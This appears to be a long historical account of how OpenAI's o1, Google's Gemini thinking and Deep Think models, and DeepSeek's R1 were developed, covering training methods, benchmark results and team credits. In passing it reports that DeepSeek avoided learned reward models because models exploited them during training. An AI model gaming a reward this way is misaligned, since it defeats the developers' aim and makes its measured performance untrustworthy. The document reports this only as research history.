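Formal proof has remained useful. In May 2026 Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Nexus, which has solved long-standing open problems with proofs that a computer can check. But according to Aarhus University, where one of the AlphaProof Nexus paper's co-authors works, the strongest systems for research mathematics, both formal and informal, are now typically agents built around general language models.

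## How OpenAI built o1, and who built it, 2023–2025

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 could only do mathematics. OpenAI's o1 was a general language model that had learned to reason in ordinary text. OpenAI had been working towards this since about 2020, first with prompts and later with reinforcement learning.

### Early attempts with prompts

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, recalled in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that researchers were beginning to experiment with test-time compute in 2020, when the company had just trained GPT-3. He said they started developing the idea of reasoning in 2021.

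Giambattista Parascandolo joined OpenAI that year to work on it. In OpenAI's talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), he showed slides from one of his first research meetings, about what happens if you ask a model to think. In one problem, a shop sells 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, and each bag weighs 7 kilograms. GPT-3 gave the total weight as 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When Parascandolo asked it to think first, it added 203 kilograms for the morning to 119 for the afternoon and got 322. But this did not always work. When asked to count the musical instruments among a clarinet, a piano and a dog, GPT-3 reasoned that a piano is not an instrument.

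More pretraining would not easily have fixed this. People rarely write down everything they think while solving a problem, so most text contains only the finished answer. OpenAI could have paid people to write out their reasoning for a model to imitate. But a model that used reinforcement learning to develop its own chains of thought did even better than one that learned from human ones, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Nathan Lambert's Interconnects article *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. Silver and colleagues had found a similar result in Go, where a self-taught program overtook one that imitated experts.

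### RLSlow, Q* and Strawberry

In mid-2023, the RLSlow project produced the first results that convinced OpenAI's research leaders. Pachocki writes that he and Sidor spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime and wondering how to alert people to it.

Hunter Lightman told Sequoia Capital that he had doubted a language model would ever backtrack, since it only predicts one token after another. He changed his mind when he read the output of the model that had outscored OpenAI's specialized mathematics systems. When the model got stuck, it wrote that its approach was wrong and that it should take a step back.

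Noam Brown said in the same interview that researchers had discussed many ways of producing this behavior before they tried just letting the model think for longer, "at least as a baseline". Backtracking and self-correction then emerged without anyone designing them. Altman also calls Pachocki and Sidor's scaling of reinforcement learning for Dota a baseline. In both projects, the simple method that researchers tried for comparison was the one that worked. This is some of the better evidence that a belief in trying simple methods passed from the games projects to o1, although not all the researchers who held it came from games.

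The dates fit Brown's own account that others at OpenAI had started this work before he arrived. In June 2023, around the time of the first RLSlow results, he announced that he would now investigate how to make the methods he had used in poker and Diplomacy "truly general", in a post quoted in Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project*. His influence seems to have come later. Lightman recalls that Brown kept asking why they didn't let the model think for longer, and that the model improved each time they did.

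The public first heard of the work as Q*. A few days after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that staff had written to the board about a powerful discovery, and that a model called Q* could solve mathematics problems at the level of grade-school students. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one, according to The Decoder. Understanding AI noted that later reporting had not connected Altman's removal to Q*, so the connection looks weak.

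The reported ability was also modest, since by May 2023 OpenAI's step-by-step verifier was already helping GPT-4 solve most of a much harder set of competition problems. If the researchers were as excited as Reuters' source said, they were presumably excited about how the new model had learned and how much further the training could go.

By the summer of 2024, Q* was known as Strawberry. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) described it as a special form of post-training. One source compared it to the Self-Taught Reasoner, a 2022 method from Stanford in which a model repeatedly creates its own training data, much as OpenAI's theorem provers had done. Many people later assumed that the name referred to a popular test that language models failed, counting the r's in "strawberry". Lightman says it came from a box of strawberries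 that somebody in the room was eating when a code name was needed.

RLSlow was probably an early part of the effort that led from Q* to o1, though Pachocki does not say how RLSlow relates to Q*. TechCrunch also dates the Q* breakthrough to 2023, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* traces a single line of work from Q* through Strawberry to o1, with Jerry Tworek working on it throughout.

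### People, chips and the release

Soon after the breakthrough, OpenAI set up a team under Daniel Selsam to develop it. The company called this the Agents team because, according to TechCrunch, it did not yet distinguish between reasoning models and agents that carry out tasks. The team's work then became part of the larger o1 project, which needed researchers and GPUs that other teams also wanted.

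Researchers at OpenAI had always had to negotiate with its leaders for resources, and the surest way to get them was to demonstrate a breakthrough. Lightman told TechCrunch that research there was "bottom up" and that the company backed o1 once it saw the evidence. Brown gives more credit to the leaders, who he says believed that something in this direction had to work and kept investing after early failures. The two accounts are compatible, particularly since Pachocki, one of those leaders, followed the project closely enough to stay up over its first results. Some former employees told TechCrunch that OpenAI could prioritize o1 because it cared more about building the smartest possible model than about products.

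OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024. *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* (Metz, 2024) described the release as an attempt to stay ahead in a crowded market. People inside the company had questioned whether the preview was worth releasing at all. Brown recalled a big debate about whether users would be disappointed by a model that was not better at everything. The researchers wanted to show where the method was heading, and he was pleasantly surprised that so many people understood this.

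OpenAI released o3, the next major step, in April 2025. It could use tools, such as a web browser, during its chain of thought. McGrew said OpenAI already wanted this while it was training o1, but that it was difficult to implement. An internal document that Reuters saw in May 2024, before either model was released, described using Strawberry models to browse the web and do research on their own. In The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025), Tworek described o1 as a technology demonstration that was good at puzzles, and o3 as the shift to using tools.

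### What OpenAI has disclosed about the training

OpenAI kept most of the method secret. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it announced o1 and said that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. Accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more compute for this training and as the model spent longer on each problem. The announcement graphs both trends with compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal improvement required multiplying the compute by about the same factor.

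In standard training with verifiable rewards, the reward depends on the answer, not the chain of thought. Pachocki says OpenAI similarly scales up optimization on the outcomes of reasoning while trying not to supervise the reasoning itself, partly so that people can monitor it. If OpenAI trained o1 this way from the start, it did not use the step-by-step rewards that Lightman and colleagues had argued for in 2023.

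Rewarding a model for correct answers can still change how it reasons. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at some problems and stops to check its work in 20 of them. Half of those 20 attempts succeed, compared with a quarter of the other 80. That makes 10 successes with checking and 20 without, so checking appears in a third of the successful attempts but only a fifth of all attempts. If developers train the model to imitate its successes, it will check its work about a third of the time. If the success rates stay the same, the share rises to a half after a second round and two-thirds after a third. This simplified example is not OpenAI's algorithm, but it shows how rewards for correct answers can produce habits like checking and backtracking without explicit instruction, provided that the model sometimes does these things already.

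OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high school mathematicians in the United States. Each exam has 15 problems.

| Model | One sample | Most common answer of 64 | Best of 1,000, by learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | not reported |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 93% |

(The main text of the announcement gives GPT-4o 12%, while the appendix gives the two figures shown here.)

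With a single chain of thought per problem, o1 scored 65 percentage points higher than GPT-4o. Taking the most common of 64 answers added only another nine. In the last column, a separate scoring function ranked 1,000 answers, which is essentially the verifier method that Cobbe and colleagues had used on school problems in 2021. To reach 93%, o1 must have found the right answer at least once in 1,000 attempts on about 14 of the 15 problems. On some of those problems, then, most of o1's attempts were wrong, but the scoring function picked out a correct one.

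Choosing well among candidate solutions mattered even more in programming. OpenAI gave a version of o1 further training in programming and tested it under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions for each. The system wrote many programs and chose which to submit using the public test cases, extra tests written by the model and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, in the middle of the field, while random choices would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem and no selection by the system, the model scored 362, enough for a gold medal, because the olympiad's judging program in effect picked out the correct solutions.

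Human evaluators strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. This pattern is consistent with training that mainly rewarded checkable answers, although OpenAI has not published a list of its training problems.

Reinforcement learning produced the long chains of thought, but how well they worked also depended on the pretraining data. Hongyu Ren said in OpenAI's October 2024 talk that the smaller o1-mini went through the same intensive reinforcement learning, after pretraining that gave extra weight to data about reasoning. It cost 80% less to use than o1-preview and did better on the AIME, but it knew fewer facts.

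### Tree search and self-play

Before the release, many observers expected o1 to work much more like AlphaGo. In late 2023, Understanding AI guessed that Q* combined a language model with AlphaGo-style search, and that the ultimate aim was for models to improve by playing against themselves. Brown's hiring was one of the main clues. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Q* was probably OpenAI's attempt at planning and that the company had "pretty much hired Noam Brown to work on that". After the release, Lambert still wrote in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* that Q* had probably used some form of tree search over reasoning steps.

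According to leehanchung (2024), an OpenAI researcher then said in a public Q&A that o1 is a single model and not a larger system. This makes it unlikely that the released model runs a tree search with a separate value network. Lambert later changed his mind and argued in Interconnects that large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable answers could explain o1 without any tree search or rewards for individual steps. He thought AlphaZero's approach would be very hard to apply to language, because a model would have to write one reliable step at a time, branch off and check each branch.

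Backtracking within a chain of thought serves some of the same purposes as search but works differently. AlphaGo Zero recorded how often it had tried each move and could return to any position in its tree. o1 writes one long text, so when it abandons an idea, the failed attempt stays in the text and the model continues after it.

Understanding AI had discussed this possibility in 2023, using the example of a seating plan for 15 wedding guests with many dislikes among them. GPT-4 filled three tables sensibly, but the remaining guests refused to sit together. The model could have backtracked by writing more text, but the article predicted that this would not scale well. It instead proposed something like a backspace key and a record of the combinations already tried, though o1 apparently used neither.

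Although o1 runs as a single model, OpenAI could have used tree search to train it, teaching the model to reproduce in a single pass what the search found. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own searches in much the same way. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers this and three other possibilities: OpenAI might have trained the model on its successful attempts, rewarded individual steps, or stitched failed and successful attempts together into examples of self-correction. The post notes that tree search would help explain backtracking, but is complicated and expensive and had seen little success in public research. It considers the stitched examples unlikely because they conflict with Brown's account that self-correction emerged by itself. That account is also evidence against tree search, though weaker.

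There is even less evidence that OpenAI used self-play to train o1. A model can train on problems with known answers without an opponent, and OpenAI's disclosures about o1 don't mention models competing or setting problems for each other.

o1 more closely resembles theorem-proving systems. On the day of its release, Jason Rute wrote in a discussion with van Doorn and Topaz (2024) on the Lean community's chat server that OpenAI's approach was very reminiscent of what worked for formal proof, where systems use extra computation at test time and improve through reinforcement learning. o1's methods therefore draw less on game-playing research than AlphaProof's do. AlphaProof kept AlphaZero's search almost intact, whereas the known parts of o1 look more like OpenAI Five, which used a familiar kind of training at a much larger scale.

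### The people on the credits page

OpenAI's credits for o1 list 21 foundational contributors and seven leaders of the reasoning research, with Tworek as overall leader. They list the safety staff separately. The table sorts these 28 people by their main published work before they joined OpenAI's research on reasoning, which includes its mathematics projects from 2020 onwards. It leaves people unclassified if no paper or biography clearly shows where they belong.

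| Main earlier work | Foundational contributors | Research leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning or search for games, control or formal proof | Ilge Akkaya, Noam Brown, Karl Cobbe, Daniel Selsam | Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor, Jerry Tworek, Wojciech Zaremba |
| Language models or text | Ahmed El-Kishky, Jason Wei | Lukasz Kaiser |
| Other or mixed | Hunter Lightman, Giambattista Parascandolo, Hongyu Ren, Ilya Sutskever | none |
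| Unclassified | Trapit Bansal, Hyung Won Chung, Jonathan Gordon, Lukas Kondraciuk, Vineet Kosaraju, Mostafa Rohaninejad, Max Schwarzer, Francis Song, Kevin Yu, Shengjia Zhao, Wenda Zhou | Mark Chen, Liam Fedus |

Several of these choices are debatable. Selsam is in the first row because he worked on logic problems and formal reasoning, although NeuroSAT did not use reinforcement learning. Kaiser also worked on reinforcement learning for Atari games in 2019, according to OpenAI's introduction to one of his talks, but he is much better known for the Transformer. Wei led the 2022 paper on prompting models to write out their steps, which Brown treats as a forerunner of o1 in his Stanford lecture. El-Kishky's doctorate included large-scale text analysis, Ren had studied graphs, and Parascandolo had studied how neural networks generalize to unfamiliar data. Lightman came from engineering, and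 Sutskever had worked on both language and Go.

Of the 15 people in the first three rows, eight came from games, control or formal proof, and three from language. Schwarzer is generally known for reinforcement learning, and Chung and Fedus for language models, so including them would bring the counts to nine and five. With ten names still unclassified, it is unclear which group was larger among the contributors. The picture is clearer for the seven leaders, at least four of whom had worked on Dota or robotics at OpenAI. Three more people who worked on Dota, Christopher Hesse, David Farhi and Jie Tang, are among the eight credited with supporting leadership.

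The rule makes the rows look somewhat more separate than they are. Pachocki, Sidor and Zaremba had all led work on language models before o1. Altman's list of the four people behind the initial ideas is also evenly divided, pairing Pachocki and Sidor with Sutskever and Kaiser.

Of the eight people in the first row, only Brown was known for programs that search through possible moves during a game. Pachocki, Sidor, Tworek, Zaremba and Akkaya had all worked on projects that trained one network on an enormous amount of simulated experience and then let it act without looking ahead. Tree search was never their method, so its apparent absence from o1 is not evidence against their influence.

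The leadership of o1 had little overlap with that of InstructGPT, OpenAI's first major post-training project. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, John Schulman, Paul Christiano, Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike all wrote or led the InstructGPT work, and none of them appears in o1's credits. (The Leike listed among the contributors is Reimar Leike.) Leaving OpenAI before the release did not by itself exclude someone from the credits, since Sutskever is listed and had left four months earlier. InstructGPT had many more authors than these six, so some of its team may have worked on o1 in other roles.

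The link to the mathematics projects is much stronger. At least a quarter of o1's 28 most senior researchers had contributed to GSM8K or to the work on step-by-step verification: Cobbe, Kosaraju, Tworek, Kaiser, Lightman, Sutskever and Selsam.

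## Who led Gemini's thinking models and Deep Think, 2024–2026

Google released its first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in December 2024, three months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Jack Rae, who had spent years training language models, was the technical lead for "thinking", Google's name for this kind of reasoning. OpenAI, by contrast, had put veterans of its Dota and robotics projects in charge of o1. A few of AlphaProof's developers later helped Gemini win gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but AlphaProof's three leaders do not appear in the credits.

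### A quick start after o1

In *Scaling "Thinking"*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about Gemini 2.5 Pro, Rae said that Google assembled groups to work on thinking and test-time compute in September and October 2024, and that within about a month they had results they considered breakthroughs. The dates suggest that o1 prompted the effort. Rae did not say so, but he said that researchers now notice very quickly when a model improves in a new way.

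Google could move fast because it already had experience with reinforcement learning (RL) on language models. According to Rae, it had been training Gemini on tasks with verifiable rewards for at least a year and had released models trained this way. He credited many "reasoning researchers and RL experts" with gradual progress and said there was no single key discovery. DeepMind employed many RL experts because of its work on games, so games research probably helped indirectly.

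In the conference talk *Thinking Deeper in Gemini* (2025), Rae traced the idea through the history of language modeling, from Claude Shannon's word statistics of 1948 through recurrent networks to Transformers, with each advance removing a limit on the one before. In Rae's account, the remaining limit by 2024 was that a model did a fixed amount of computation between reading a question and starting its answer. The only game-playing program Rae mentioned was DQN, DeepMind's Atari player, as an example of something Gemini could now re-create in minutes. Noam Brown had identified the same limit through his work on poker, so a background in games was one way to see the problem but not the only one.

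Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper, also came from language research. Google brought him back in 2024 through a deal worth up to $2.5 billion with his company, Character.AI. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.0 "Flash Thinking" is Google's answer to OpenAI's o1* reported that he returned to work on reasoning models and that Flash Thinking was apparently the first result. It is unclear how much of the model was his work and how much came from Rae's groups.

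### What Google has disclosed about the training

A language model runs its network once for each token it writes. Writing 20,000 tokens of thought before a 500-token answer therefore takes 41 times as many runs as writing the answer alone.

Google trains Gemini to use these tokens through reinforcement learning that rewards correct results. Rae said his team had been unsure whether such a vague signal would be enough and how much structure to build into the reasoning. Then, on a problem about predicting whole numbers, an early model proposed a formula, tested it, wrote that it did not work and tried something else. The same behavior had surprised researchers at OpenAI.

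Rae also shared the Dota team's preference for simple methods. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he favored the simplest recipe that produced a strong model, with as few assumptions as possible about how it should think. His team experimented with human data but found it hard to get much value from telling people to write down their reasoning. He thought people might not be good at describing their inner monologue. Because Rae, a language-model researcher at Google, reached much the same view as Pachocki and Sidor, it is harder to attribute that view to experience with games.

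The fullest technical account is *Gemini 2.5* (2025), by Google's Gemini Team. It reports that Google used more compute for reinforcement learning than it had for earlier models, and focused on verifiable rewards and "model-based generative rewards", in which a language model apparently assesses the answer. Some of the tasks required several actions or the use of tools. Post-training still included human preference data. On LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the usual Elo scale, that means people would prefer the newer model's answer about two-thirds of the time. Better data and pretraining also contributed to the gain.

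Flash Thinking had been a separate experimental model, whereas Gemini 2.5 could think about any kind of task, including questions about images and video. The model normally controlled how long it thought, but users could set a thinking budget, which limited the number of tokens. When the Gemini Team raised the budget, accuracy improved on tests of mathematics, programming and science. Rae's graph of several Gemini models, which plotted test-time compute on a logarithmic scale, showed a similar trend, as OpenAI had found with o1.

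### Deep Think combines several lines of thought

Google announced Deep Think in May 2025 as a mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro for very hard problems. It has a much larger thinking budget and follows several lines of thought at once. In an example Rae showed, the model began a proof by contradiction, explored one approach using Rolle's theorem and another using Newton's inequalities, then combined ideas from both into a correct proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the median contestant on problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and Deep Think reached the 65th percentile.

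OpenAI's earlier methods generated many complete solutions and picked one. Combining partial solutions can succeed more often. Suppose a proof has two halves, and each line of thought has an independent 30% chance of getting each half right. A single line completes the proof 9% of the time, and at least one of eight lines completes it 53% of the time. If the model could recognize every correct half and join them, eight lines would produce a complete proof 89% of the time. A model will sometimes misjudge which parts are correct, however, and Rae did not explain how Deep Think combines its lines of thought.

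Deep Think explores several possibilities before committing to one, which only loosely resembles AlphaGo's search. Google doesn't mention visit counts or a value network in its public descriptions of Deep Think, and the method seems at least as close to sampling many solutions from a language model.

### Gold without formal proof

An advanced version of Deep Think entered the 2025 olympiad. The organizers' graders marked its solutions by the same criteria as the students' and gave full marks on five of the six problems. In Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Google DeepMind contrasted the result with the previous year's:

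| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini with Deep Think |
| Problems | Experts translated them into formal language | The model read the official wording |
| Proofs | Formal, checked by computer | Ordinary language |
| Time | 19 seconds for one problem, up to three days for others | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Score | 28 of 42 (silver) | 35 of 42 (gold) |

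Google trained this version of Gemini further with new reinforcement learning techniques that could use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem proving. It also gave the model a selection of high-quality solutions to other problems and some general advice on olympiad questions. Luong and Lockhart do not say how Google scored proofs in ordinary language during training, which software cannot check the way Lean checks formal proofs. The organizers confirmed that the submitted answers were complete and correct, but did not examine the system itself.

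The solutions were also easier to read than AlphaProof's long case-by-case proof from 2024. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the graders found them clear and precise, and most of them easy to follow.

Google commissioned Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which assessed the publicly available version. Epoch AI judged that the model could be a helpful research assistant and had become better at using background knowledge and calculating precisely, but that it showed limited creativity and sometimes struggled with citations.

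Google had decided against entering AlphaProof again. Yi Tay, who led model training for the 2025 entry, discussed the decision in Latent Space's *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore* (2026). The reasoning was, "If one model can't do it, can we get to AGI?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Latent Space calls the choice bold and contrary to the consensus at the time. The team trained the final model in about a week and did not know it had reached gold until the human scores came in.

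Google dropped formal proof because the team wanted to find out whether a general model could do the same work, not because AlphaProof had failed. Even a perfect score from a specialized prover would not have settled that question.

### Which developers carried over

The table compares the credits for both years to show how many people moved from AlphaProof to the Gemini project. It counts the leaders and key contributors Google DeepMind named in 2024, and those of them who appear again among the coordinators, leaders and key contributors in 2025. It leaves out advisers, Lean experts and people thanked for general support.

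| Group in 2024 | People | Named again in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | 19 | 4: Edward Lockhart, Lei Yu, Aja Huang, Miklós Horváth |
| Systems for proposing answers to AlphaProof's problems | 8 | 1: Goran Žužić |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 8 | 8: Trieu Trinh, Yuri Chervonyi, Mirek Olšák, Xiaomeng Yang, Hoang Nguyen, Junehyuk Jung, Dawsen Hwang, Marcelo Menegali |
| Natural-language system | 16 | 5: Golnaz Ghiasi, Garrett Bingham, Jung, Nguyen, Hwang |

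Jung, Nguyen and Hwang appear twice because they worked on both of the last two systems. Thang Luong, who had led the work on both, set the technical direction in 2025 and shared coordination with Lockhart. Of the 37 people in the 2025 group, 16 had been leaders or key contributors the year before.

AlphaProof's leaders (Thomas Hubert, Rishi Mehta and Laurent Sartran) are not among the 37, and neither are David Silver, Julian Schrittwieser or Tom Zahavy. None of the six is in the long list of people thanked for support and advice either. Silver was one of three advisers in 2024, and the other two, Quoc Le and Pushmeet Kohli, returned in 2025.

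The simplest explanation for these credits is that Luong's team took on the new project and a few AlphaProof developers joined it. Google did not necessarily push AlphaProof's leaders aside. Luong and Lockhart wrote that work on the formal systems was continuing, and Hubert and colleagues published their account of AlphaProof in Nature that November. The credits also give little information about the backgrounds of the 21 newcomers, some of whom may have worked on reinforcement learning elsewhere.

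Four people nevertheless provide a direct link to AlphaProof, and one of them, Huang, also co-authored the AlphaGo Zero paper. As joint coordinator, Lockhart was more than a minor participant. Some of the theorem-proving data may also have come from AlphaProof, although Google has not disclosed its source. Google has not disclosed any use of the distinctive parts of the AlphaZero method, and the 2025 model had no formal checker.

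### The people in charge of Gemini

Gemini began as a merger of two research programs. In a May 2026 conversation (The Transcript Desk, *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*), Jeff Dean recalled writing in a half-page memo that it was silly for Google to split its ideas and computing power between separate teams. Dean had helped direct PaLM, Google's earlier language model, and Oriol Vinyals had led similar work at DeepMind. The joint project started in early 2023, and its name, Latin for "twins", refers to the merger.

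Among Gemini's leaders, Vinyals and Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, had the strongest ties to game-playing research. Kavukcuoglu led the work behind DQN, which learned Atari games by reinforcement learning, and Vinyals co-led AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) also credits Vinyals with earlier work on seq2seq, a method for turning one sequence of words into another, and Kavukcuoglu with WaveNet, which generates speech. WaveNet produces sound one small piece at a time, each based on what came before, much as a language model produces text.

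Most of these leaders had left by the end of summer 2026. Rae left for Meta in 2025. Shazeer, by then a co-lead of Gemini, left for OpenAI in June 2026. On August 5, Dean and Vinyals announced a startup with Le and Sanjay Ghemawat. The same day, Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind's daily operations and Gemini's development, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Hassabis, who had led DeepMind since before AlphaGo, became the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.

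The change at the top may have been smaller than it looked. Google had already made Kavukcuoglu its chief AI architect in June 2025 (Reuters, *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*, 2025), and Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argued that he, not Hassabis, had been running the laboratory day to day. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026) that they had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office, whereas Google co-founder Sergey Brin was "incredibly hands-on". A Google spokesperson replied that Hassabis was present and regularly visited the California office. If the engineer's impression is right, Hassabis, DeepMind's best-known advocate of games research, had little to do with the everyday work on Gemini.

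Kavukcuoglu still led Gemini in late 2026. He announced Google's strongest model on October 28, in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), and Google made it generally available on November 10. It is less clear who has directed the research on thinking since Rae left, though Tay headed a team in Singapore called Reasoning and AGI as of January 2026. The heads of research at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had once led major projects on reinforcement learning for games. But Pachocki also led the research behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, while a specialist in language models led that work at Google.

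## Reasoning models at DeepSeek, Anthropic and other laboratories, 2024–2026

In January 2025, four months after o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched o1 in mathematics. DeepSeek had no Dota or AlphaGo team. Anthropic, founded by people who had worked on GPT-3 and preference tuning, released its first reasoning model in February. These laboratories are the nearest thing to a control group, because if they could build reasoning models without game-playing veterans in charge, the method did not depend on those veterans. DeepSeek is the most useful case because it published its method and a list of who did what.

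### GRPO, a cheaper form of PPO

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., February 2024) introduced DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), before OpenAI released o1. GRPO is a simplified version of PPO, which OpenAI had used for both Dota 2 and InstructGPT.

PPO usually estimates advantages using a second network, the value model, which predicts the expected reward. This network is about as large as the language model itself, so it takes up a lot of memory and computing power. Its predictions are also difficult to get right, because it has to predict the reward at every token, while the reward usually arrives only at the end of an answer.

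GRPO drops the value model. For each question, the language model writes a group of $G$ answers, which receive rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. The group's average serves as the expectation, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model writes four answers with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Training therefore makes everything in the two correct answers more likely, including any mistakes the model made along the way.

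The rest of the objective combines PPO's clipping with the drift penalty from preference tuning:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\left(q_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(q_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\right)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\rho).$$

As before, $q_i$ is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\rho$ is the reference model that $\pi$ should stay close to.

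Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If only one of 16 answers is correct, its advantage is +3.9, while each wrong answer gets −0.26. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards such groups. GRPO thus depends on questions that the model gets right some of the time, the kind of problem AlphaProof's developers also favored during training.

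Shao and colleagues first used GRPO, with a learned reward model, on a language model with 7 billion parameters, raising its score on the MATH competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. Pretraining on 120 billion tokens of mathematical text, which the team had collected from the web, had contributed more to the score. Before any post-training, the model already scored 36.2%, slightly above Google's Minerva, which was 77 times larger.

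GRPO seems to have been more a convenience than a breakthrough. In DeepSeek's tests on MATH, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual settings but almost as well after careful tuning. Researchers still use GRPO with rule-based checking, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which leaves out the drift penalty.

### R1-Zero learned from right and wrong answers

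DeepSeek built R1 in stages, beginning with an experimental model called R1-Zero. The team started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It skipped the usual step of training the model to imitate good answers because it hypothesized that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

DeepSeek used a short template to prompt R1-Zero to write out its reasoning and then its answer. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. A program gave one reward for a correct result and another for following the format. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check, and it avoided learned reward models because it had seen models exploit them during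 large-scale training.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, the high school math competition that OpenAI used to test o1, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew longer, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. In one example, it stopped partway through solving an equation with nested square roots and went back to check its work from the beginning. Researchers at OpenAI and Google had seen the same behavior emerge in their own models.

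DeepSeek kept the drift penalty but weakened it, using a coefficient of 0.001 compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Every 400 steps, the team also replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero. The model could therefore move far from where it started. For the first round of reinforcement learning on R1 itself, the team set the clipping value $\epsilon$ to 10, where PPO's usual value is 0.2. Training could then keep raising the probability of a good token until it was 11 times as likely as before. DeepSeek found that a low value cut off learning from many tokens, while a high one could make training unstable.

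Memorization is unlikely to explain much of the 2024 AIME result, although some of the problems, or discussions of similar ones, might have been in the pretraining data. The finished R1 did nearly as well on the 2025 exam, solving 75% of the problems, compared with 80% for o1.

### Why the pretrained model mattered

DeepSeek first tried the same training on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME. The smaller models' answers got longer but also more repetitive. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

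A simple calculation suggests one reason. If a model has a 15.6% chance of solving a problem, at least one of 16 attempts will succeed 93% of the time, so GRPO nearly always has something to reinforce. At a 1% chance, this happens only 15% of the time, and most of the computing goes to waste. (In practice the chance varies from problem to problem, so even a weak model will have some questions to learn from.)

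DeepSeek later applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialized in mathematics. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. Good pretraining in mathematics could evidently make up for some of the disadvantage of a model's small size.

This experiment also addressed the suspicion that R1-Zero owed its habits of reasoning to OpenAI's models. The training data for its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, included web pages with many answers written by those models. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, before o1 came out, so its training data could not have included o1's output. The improvement shows that the training can work without a reasoning model to copy, although 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's score.

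Smaller models learn to reason better by imitating a stronger model than by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on the AIME. Another, trained to imitate 800,000 examples generated with R1, scored 72.6%. Once one laboratory had published a strong reasoning model, others could therefore get much of its ability without doing large-scale reinforcement learning themselves.

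### R1 also needed preference tuning

R1-Zero was good at solving problems but unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, and it wrote poorly. DeepSeek dealt with this in four steps:

1. It collected a few thousand examples of reasoning, many of them from R1-Zero's correct solutions. People and another DeepSeek model rewrote these in a more natural, conversational style, and the team trained the pretrained model to imitate them.
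2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
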